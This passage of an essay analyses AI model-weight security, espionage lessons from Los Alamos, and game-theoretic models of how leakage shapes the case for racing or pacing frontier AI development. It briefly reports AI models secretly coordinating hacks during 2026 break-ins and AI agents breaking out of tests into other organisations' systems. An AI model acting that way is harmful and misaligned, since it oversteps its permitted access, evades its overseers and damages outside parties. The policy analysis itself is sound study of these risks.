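SL5 is a very demanding standard. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), the attacker it is meant to stop may have more than 1,000 people and several years. While hackers look for weaknesses, other staff can recruit the target's employees, tamper with hardware before delivery or study a data center's electricity use for clues to the models inside. Nevo told AI Frontiers that a national AI project would need SL5 only if it had to keep out a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China.

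Nobody yet knows how to reach SL5 while selling access to a model. According to Nevo, there is no way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers cannot extract its weights. Cryptographers know from decades of experience that someone can use a secret key 100 million times without giving it away, but AI developers have no such experience. Researchers have already worked out a small part of an OpenAI model's weights just by sending it queries.

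AI companies seem to be well short of SL5. Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4. It said the new standard, which is roughly SL3, was meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not states that specifically targeted the company. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated forum summary, puts most companies at SL2 or SL3 and estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and a massive investment. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls the companies' security "far from where it needs to be" to withstand a state's priority attacks.

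Most of these ratings are estimates by outsiders, who can't inspect much. In its 2026 report on the July break-ins, OpenAI effectively conceded that its research systems needed better security, promising tighter network and access controls, stricter confinement of the programs it runs, regular automated security tests and better monitoring.

A company can also fall on RAND's scale without changing its defences, because the scale depends on what attackers can do. RAND described the attackers of 2024 by how many people they had and how much time and money they could spend. AI can now do some of those people's work. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* covers a talk on the July incident, where the speakers expected malicious groups to soon do deliberately what OpenAI's models had done by accident. If a criminal group can rent AI that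 matches a state's hacking team, defences that stopped such groups in 2024 may no longer stop them.

### Los Alamos and the AI companies

The Manhattan Project was much less secure than AI Frontiers suggests when it cites the project as an example of strict security. AI Frontiers describes rigorous FBI checks on almost 129,000 workers and says that people at Los Alamos could not communicate with the outside world. But the Army did not at first tell the FBI that the project existed, and Hall found a Soviet contact while on leave in New York.

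Most of the known Los Alamos spies acted out of political conviction, and Fuchs turned down the money his courier offered him, while Ding wanted to start a company. Money is probably a more common motive in AI, because investors as well as governments will pay for what an engineer knows. Much of this knowledge also moves legally, because engineers who change jobs take years of experience with them, including their knowledge of which experiments failed.

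Governments can vet people more thoroughly than companies, because a government background check can take months or years, and a company that made engineers wait that long would lose many of them to competitors. Vetting also misses people, as it missed Fuchs. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took a large number of the agency's secret files. Anne Neuberger, then the NSA's chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognise that trusted insiders could be a threat. Afterwards it began to require two people to approve sensitive actions, and it monitored all its staff for unusual behaviour. Such measures would have had a better chance of stopping Ding than questions about his loyalty, because he gave himself away by copying files.

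Los Alamos relied heavily on foreign-born scientists, and so do AI companies. AI Frontiers cites one measure, based on where researchers took their first degrees, by which nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China. Many of the foreigners at Los Alamos had fled Germany or its allies, which the United States was fighting, whereas many AI researchers in the United States come from China, which Americans now see as their main rival. The Chinese government can put pressure on their relatives who still live there.

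Thieves can now copy far more material, far faster. Fuchs brought 50 pages to one of his meetings in New York, and Ding took about a year to copy two thousand pages. A two-terabyte file of weights would take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. But because the file is so large, a company can slow a theft by limiting transfer speeds. At a hundredth of that speed, copying would take more than 18 days, which would give the company time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits on transfer speed in 2025.

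Limits on data traffic don't protect a training method that fits on one page. Nevo points out that most work in an AI company doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights, so SL5 rules would burden only small groups. Methods are harder to restrict because researchers need to know a training method to improve it. Los Alamos had the same problem with implosion, which Fuchs could give away because he was helping to develop it.

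### What tighter security costs

Strict security slows research. Dean Ball, a policy researcher at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than live on an isolated site in North Dakota. Nevo's plan to restrict only the people who handle weights would slow research less, but even ordinary precautions take time. According to a headline in The Decoder, OpenAI slowed its research after the break-ins of July 2026. A company that tightens security alone slows down while its competitors carry on. This is one reason governments will probably have to help, according to the forum summary.

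Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to learn from a company's mistakes. Later that July, Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, urged the company to share "far more details" of the break-ins so that others could learn from them. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports growing calls for such disclosure. OpenAI later published its technical report. The newsletter Interconnects argued that the public also needed to know the models' exact instructions and what kind of models they were, because the testers might have encouraged them to hack.

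Most of this information would be little use to a spy. Knowing whether someone told a model not to hack doesn't help a rival build its own, but a detailed description of an unreleased model might. A company that cites security to keep both secret is protecting itself from embarrassment as well as theft.

Efforts to prevent theft may harm foreign-born staff most. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that a large fraction of frontier researchers in American companies are Chinese nationals, and that China's Communist Party uses people with family or financial ties to the mainland as sources, including American citizens. The danger is real, but those ties are so common that they are almost no evidence that any one person is a spy. A rule against foreigners at Los Alamos would have kept out the spy Fuchs, but also Bethe, Fermi and von Neumann. It would still have let in Hall, Greenglass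 and Seborer, spies who were born in the United States. Wen Ho Lee spent nine months in jail under suspicion of spying, but prosecutors never charged him with it. Ding did commit theft, but the judge later found too little evidence for an FBI official's claim that he had stolen "on behalf of China's government".

Suspicion can also drive skilled people to a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket engineer who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his American security clearance in 1950 because the FBI suspected him of being a communist. The United States kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the development of its first ballistic missiles. In October 1966 China launched one of them with a live nuclear warhead.

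## What leakage does to the argument for racing

Suppose a follower could build a weapon on its own by month 30, or copy the leader's within eight months of the leader's success. If the leader succeeds in month L, the follower succeeds in month 30 or month L + 8, whichever comes first.

| Leader succeeds | Follower succeeds | Route | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| month 12 | month 20 | copying | 8 months |
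| month 18 | month 26 | copying | 8 months |
| month 24 | month 30 | its own work | 6 months |
| never | month 30 | its own work | none |

In this illustrative example, a leader who finishes in month 18 instead of month 12 keeps the same eight-month lead, because the follower has to wait six months longer for something to copy. Delay shortens the lead only if the leader finishes after month 22, because the follower would then finish sooner on its own than by copying. Each month of delay beyond that point shortens the lead by a month.

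In the same way, a leader that speeds up to finish its weapon in month 12 instead of month 18 adds nothing to its lead and brings both weapons forward by six months. It may still want its own weapon sooner, as the United States did while it was at war with Germany and Japan. But the argument for racing is about staying ahead of a rival, which the extra speed does not help it do here.

### When the follower also makes progress of its own

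A follower starts learning before the leader has finished, so it is too simple to assume a fixed copying delay. Kurchatov turned towards plutonium in 1943, two years before the first American test. The follower also trains engineers and builds factories while the leader works, so the longer the leader takes, the less time the follower may need to copy the result.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) treats leakage as a steady flow. Each month the follower makes some progress through its own research, and copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap.

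Suppose the follower is 60 points behind on some scale of ability and both sides gain 10 points a month, which puts the follower six months behind. The follower gets 8 of its 10 points from the leader's work and 2 from its own. If the leader stops, the follower needs more than six months to catch up, because copying slows as the gap shrinks. It is still about 19 points behind after six months and catches up after about 12 months. In general, the catch-up time is ln(1 + u)/δ, where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month (8/60 here) and u is the ratio of copied to independent progress when the leader stops (4 here).

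Gan fits the model to a follower that is six months behind and would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The fit implies that 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. Both times are judgments by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, so the result is not a measurement of how much China depends on American work. The share is also sensitive to those judgments. In a simpler version of the model, it is 58 per cent if the follower starts eight months behind and 94 per cent if it starts four months behind.

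In the model, a leader can slow down a lot without losing its lead. However much leaks, the follower can't overtake a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research, because copying stops helping once the two are level. In Gan's example, the follower's own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's full speed at the same level of ability. The leader would stay ahead if it cut the share of its compute used for research on stronger models from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, but at 0.5 per cent it would lose its lead after about 20 months.

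This room shrinks as the follower acquires more chips. If both countries paused for a year, the follower could reach the leader's level in 8.6 months instead of 12. If they paused for two years, it could do so in 5.7 months. A follower that had as much compute as the leader from the start would need only 4.4 months.

The timing of a leader's slowdown also matters. Gan finds that some rules that slow the leader late in development can lower the leader's own risk but raise the risk of a global catastrophe, because the follower can then catch up when both have very powerful systems.

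The benefit of pausing depends heavily on whether the first country to succeed can control what happens next. In Gan's scenario, a two-year joint pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 7 per cent if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's program. If both programs run to completion, the chance after the same pause is 79 per cent.

### How the size of the lead affects safety

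*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a careful developer's lead allows. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

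Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The second team can win only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ, so its own AI would work with a probability just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to compete as long as s(1 − e) is at least as large as s − Δ. The safest level at which the leader can still be sure of this is

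s = Δ / e

or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e.

With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If theft halves the lead, the chance rises to 80 per cent. If the theft also raises enmity to 0.8, the chance reaches about 88 per cent.

Knowing more about the rival can also be dangerous in this model. For two teams with the greatest enmity, and capability varying over the same range as safety, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and 67 per cent if everyone knows. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reach a more mixed result. If states can see each other's capabilities, a wide gap makes them race less hard, while a narrow one leads them to give up much of their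 safety. In their model, open information is usually less risky than each state knowing only its own capability, except when even a small lead makes victory much more likely.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a smaller lead always makes the leader less careful, but it may also change how the follower behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can each deploy a technology now or wait until they understand it better. A more powerful version of the technology is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Unlike in the older model, the follower can still win if it is lucky.

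If enmity is moderate, or the follower's inferior version hardly works, the follower waits and takes the risk only once it has caught up, so leakage makes the race more dangerous. But if enmity is high and the inferior version has a fair chance of winning, the follower gambles on it while still behind. Leakage can then reduce the danger, because a follower that has caught up can get the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues compare this to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is level has little need to cheat, but one who is slightly behind may cut a corner. For this reason, they caution against helping the follower. They also find that less enmity never increases the risk.

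*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that followers behave this way. Participants who were behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. A government has far more to lose than a player in an experiment, so this is only weak evidence about states.

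Chinese developers were four to six months behind in the summer of 2026, close enough to count as capable followers. Whether further leakage would make the race safer or more dangerous therefore depends largely on how much each government fears the other's success, and nobody has a good measure of that fear.

### Applying the nuclear record to AI

A 2021 study by Assadi used the history of nuclear espionage to work out how theft might affect a race for advanced AI. Assadi accepted the historian David Holloway's estimate that spies saved the Soviet Union two to three years, but called it a subjective guess. Much of the evidence suggests that they saved less time, but Assadi's conclusions do not depend on the exact figure.

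Assadi argued that spies help most when the leader is ahead because of a few simple ideas, like the principle of implosion. They help less if the leader is ahead because it trains larger models, or because its researchers are better at judging which experiments to try. That judgment is tacit knowledge, which a thief can't easily copy.

On balance, Assadi expected espionage to make catastrophe more likely. It narrows the lead, lets competitors learn about each other's progress and makes them more hostile, and all three increase the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Assadi knew of the result by Stafford and colleagues but thought the added hostility would outweigh any benefit from a closer race. People who worry about catastrophe might therefore want to prevent spying even if they don't care which side wins.

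The nuclear record gives some support to the point about hostility. In 1950 Fuchs's confession helped push Truman into an all-out hydrogen bomb program.

Assadi also warned that secrecy has drawbacks. It hides safety problems from people who might solve them, and governments rarely give it up. If a careful company turns researchers away after background checks, a less careful one may hire them.

One critic replied that game theory can't settle such a question, because a model that omits a single important move may be badly wrong. A country that believes it is losing a decisive race might sabotage its rival or even go to war. The critic also saw a contradiction in wanting a leader to feel safe enough to slow down while keeping everyone's progress secret, because a leader that doesn't know it is ahead will assume the worst and neglect safety.

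The American project, for example, raced against a German bomb that was nowhere near completion. Assadi answered that a company can keep its methods secret while letting others know roughly how capable its models are. AI companies largely do this already, publishing test scores but not the details of training.

But test scores cover only released models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) formally models this gap as a delay before rivals see a company's internal progress. Hidden progress matters for pacing because a company that has slowed down can't tell whether its competitors have too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar finding by Fudenberg and Koh, who studied two companies racing under a shared risk of disaster and found that hidden capabilities made it harder for the companies to keep to a slower pace.

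The large distillation campaigns, which came after Assadi wrote, weaken the claim that theft matters less if progress comes from scale. A distiller benefits from the scale of the leader's training run without learning any of the ideas behind it.

### The pacing debate of 2026

The question became practical in September 2026. After AI agents broke out of tests and into other organisations' systems, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed Amodei's call for pacing.

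Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of these, it is unclear why the United States could still control it. If Bauschard is right, the argument for racing is weak even without leakage, because finishing first would be worth less than supporters of racing think.

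Anthropic's campaign for tighter chip controls fits well with Amodei's call to slow down. In the opening example, if chip controls delayed the date when the follower would finish independently from month 30 to month 36, the leader could take until month 28 instead of month 22 without shortening its lead. But the extra six months would help safety only if the leader used them to slow down.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, that the United States already has enough of an advantage. It has about nine times as much AI compute as China, which Parrack considers more important than a few months' lead in research. One leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at the same level of ability. It could therefore give up some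 of its lead to work on safety and security, while using only part of its chips to keep up with China.

Parrack adds that pacing might reduce overall speed only slightly. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed at least one company, OpenAI, by weeks or months.

Parrack assumes in some calculations that American companies act together. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the Americans matched it, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for using AI. If China's compute is 1 and America's is 9, the United States has 8.5 left after matching China, which is 17 times China's remaining 0.5. But if four American companies each matched China's whole research effort, the ratio would fall to 14. That margin is still very large, so the error barely weakens Parrack's case.

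The writer Dan Wang gives similar figures but draws the opposite conclusion. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, he estimates that the United States has about seven times China's compute and a lead of six to nine months. He considers that lead short and wants Americans to overcome their fears of AI so that they can extend it.

Compute is harder to steal than a model, because nobody can copy a data center over the internet. It is also an imperfect guide to progress. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that in one year Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, yet companies with far less compute can partly make up the difference by using what they have more efficiently.

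In December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that people should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide China's AI capabilities into a homegrown part, built with Chinese chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage, researchers who return home, and the use of American models as assistants. They focus on distillation in particular because it may have a large effect and is relatively fixable.

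The follower that was 60 points behind got 8 of its 10 monthly points from the leader and needed about 12 months to catch up once the leader stopped. If it had made 8 points itself and copied only 2, it would have needed less than seven months. In both cases it would have looked six months behind on the day the leader stopped. We therefore can't work out from estimates of China's current gap how much American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

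Harjas wants American companies to stop advancing the frontier until they can keep out a state's hackers. Harjas mainly fears the theft of an AI that can do research better than people, which would wipe out the American lead just when companies most needed time to make such a system safe. *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions*, a commentary on the forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for an American push, also opposed going faster and named better security as one of the changes needed first.

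If a rival could copy a new model at once, the leader would not get further ahead by hurrying. It would lose nothing by slowing down until the rival was about to succeed alone. But Harjas's rule has no such end date. One estimate is that the strictest security would take five years of research, and China might build the same system by itself well before then. The danger of theft is therefore a good reason to slow down, but not to wait indefinitely for perfect security.

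### What survives of the racing argument

Defenders of racing can reply that rivals have abilities of their own. Soviet physicists had calculated the mass of uranium a bomb would need before they saw the British figure, and Moonshot trained most of Kimi K3 before the model it allegedly copied existed. China also expects to need less from abroad. A speaker quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* found "quiet confidence" in China that it would build the chips and data centers it needed, even if it never fully caught up. This is one person's impression, but China's long investment in both makes it plausible.

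A follower's ability to succeed alone limits how far a leader can slow down. If the follower in the opening example could succeed alone in month 20 instead of month 30, a leader who finished in month 12 would have an eight-month lead, and one who finished in month 18 would have only two. The racing argument therefore still holds against a rival that would soon succeed without help. Its defenders have to show that the rival could do so, and a small gap is not enough evidence, since a follower may be close behind only because it copies.

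Another reply is that nobody can hide success, as the news of Hiroshima and the Bravo test showed. China already knows that frontier AI is possible and valuable, so an American slowdown would not make it lose interest.

That is a strong argument for keeping up with existing technology, but a much weaker one for racing to build a system that nobody has built, such as an AI that can run a research program without people. The first country to build one also proves to everyone else that it can be done, and the sooner it succeeds, the sooner its rivals find out.

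Leaders might also reduce leakage by improving security, without slowing down. Suppose that in the opening example better security raises the copying delay from 8 months to 14.

| Leader succeeds | Lead if copying takes 8 months | Lead if copying takes 14 months | Lead if nothing leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| month 12 | 8 months | 14 months | 18 months |
| month 18 | 8 months | 12 months | 12 months |
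| month 24 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |

The argument for racing is strongest for a leader that has already secured its work, because better security makes speed more valuable. Finishing in month 12 instead of month 18 adds nothing to the lead if the delay is eight months, two months if the delay is 14 months, and six months if nothing leaks.

A leader with poor security may do better to slow down and fix it. If it spends six extra months on security and finishes in month 18, with a copying delay of 14 months, its lead is 12 months. If it finishes in month 12 with its security unchanged, its lead is only eight months. Parrack makes the same case for pacing, as a way to gain time to protect American work. But even good security slows research, and it does not stop customers from distilling a model.

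Companies often argue that their own restraint would not stop anyone else. Suppose one American company would finish in month 12 and another in month 13, and a foreign rival can copy whichever finishes first and succeed eight months later. If the first company slows down and finishes in month 18, the rival can copy the second and succeed in month 21 instead of month 20. The first company has then fallen five months behind the other American company and delayed the foreign rival by only one month.

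The reply is therefore right about a single company, but not about a government that can slow all its companies together. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to slow down together even if China refuses a deal.

Countries can make the same excuse as companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both do worse if both race than if neither does. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one country, and only their order matters.

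| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races | 4 | 2 |

Leakage can change how these outcomes rank. The country scores 4 for racing while its rival holds back because it expects a lasting advantage. If the rival soon copies its work, that outcome may be worth only 2.5, and the country then does better to hold back as long as its rival does. If the rival is racing, the country still does better to race, unless holding back would delay the rival enough to raise the payoff for holding back from 0 to above 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified if the opponent is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible.

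With the changed numbers, each country would need to know that the other was holding back. In Gan's example, a monitored pause would be worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months. By then the follower would have so many more chips that it could catch up too quickly after breaking the agreement, and the monitoring needed to deter it would cost more than the agreement was worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the pause to almost 32 months.

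Even so, a follower that cheated would not necessarily win. In Gan's example, a follower that secretly worked through a three-year pause would overtake the leader for a while, but would then have nobody to copy. The leader would restart on schedule and still finish first. Cheating would benefit the follower only if it could do something decisive while it was ahead.

### Who is responsible for a leaked capability?

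If a leader's work helps a rival build a weapon sooner, the leader has contributed to whatever the rival does with it in the time gained. In the opening example, a leader who succeeds in month 12 brings the follower's date forward from month 30 to month 20. The leader can't excuse harm done in those ten months by saying that the follower would have had the weapon anyway. This may not excuse all later harm either, since a war that starts in those months can last well beyond them.

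A leader can contribute to harm without being to blame for it, since thieves choose to steal and governments choose how to use what they receive. Still, most people would blame a gun owner more for leaving a loaded gun in an unlocked car than for having one stolen from a safe. A leader's share of the blame likewise depends on whether it could have foreseen the leak, what it did to prevent it, and how good its reasons for building the weapon were.

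By this standard, the Dutch enrichment program was more careless than Los Alamos, because it let Khan study secret designs unsupervised and had no wartime emergency to excuse its haste. Khrushchev is more directly responsible for the help he gave China, because he gave it on purpose, but he could hardly have foreseen that a Chinese bomb design would reach Libya.

AI companies can no longer say they did not expect copying, since some of them have counted the exchanges used to copy their models. A company that keeps selling a model it knows others are distilling accepts further copying as a foreseeable result. That may be justified, because honest customers benefit too, but the company should take the copying into account when it decides what to build and sell.

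Responsibility is harder to assign when there are several leaders. When one company's safeguards spoiled Z.ai's results, Z.ai's employees turned to other models. Each American company can therefore say that if it had withheld its own work, a rival would have copied another company's. If that excuse were enough, nobody would be responsible for something the companies had done together. A company that can't prevent copying alone can at least support rules that would bind all of them, and it deserves more blame if it opposes such rules while using its competitors as an excuse.

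People who argue for racing have a particular reason to accept some of this responsibility. They justify building a dangerous technology on the grounds that it would be terrible if the rival had it. The worse they think that would be, the more it should trouble them that their own work may be helping the rival get it.
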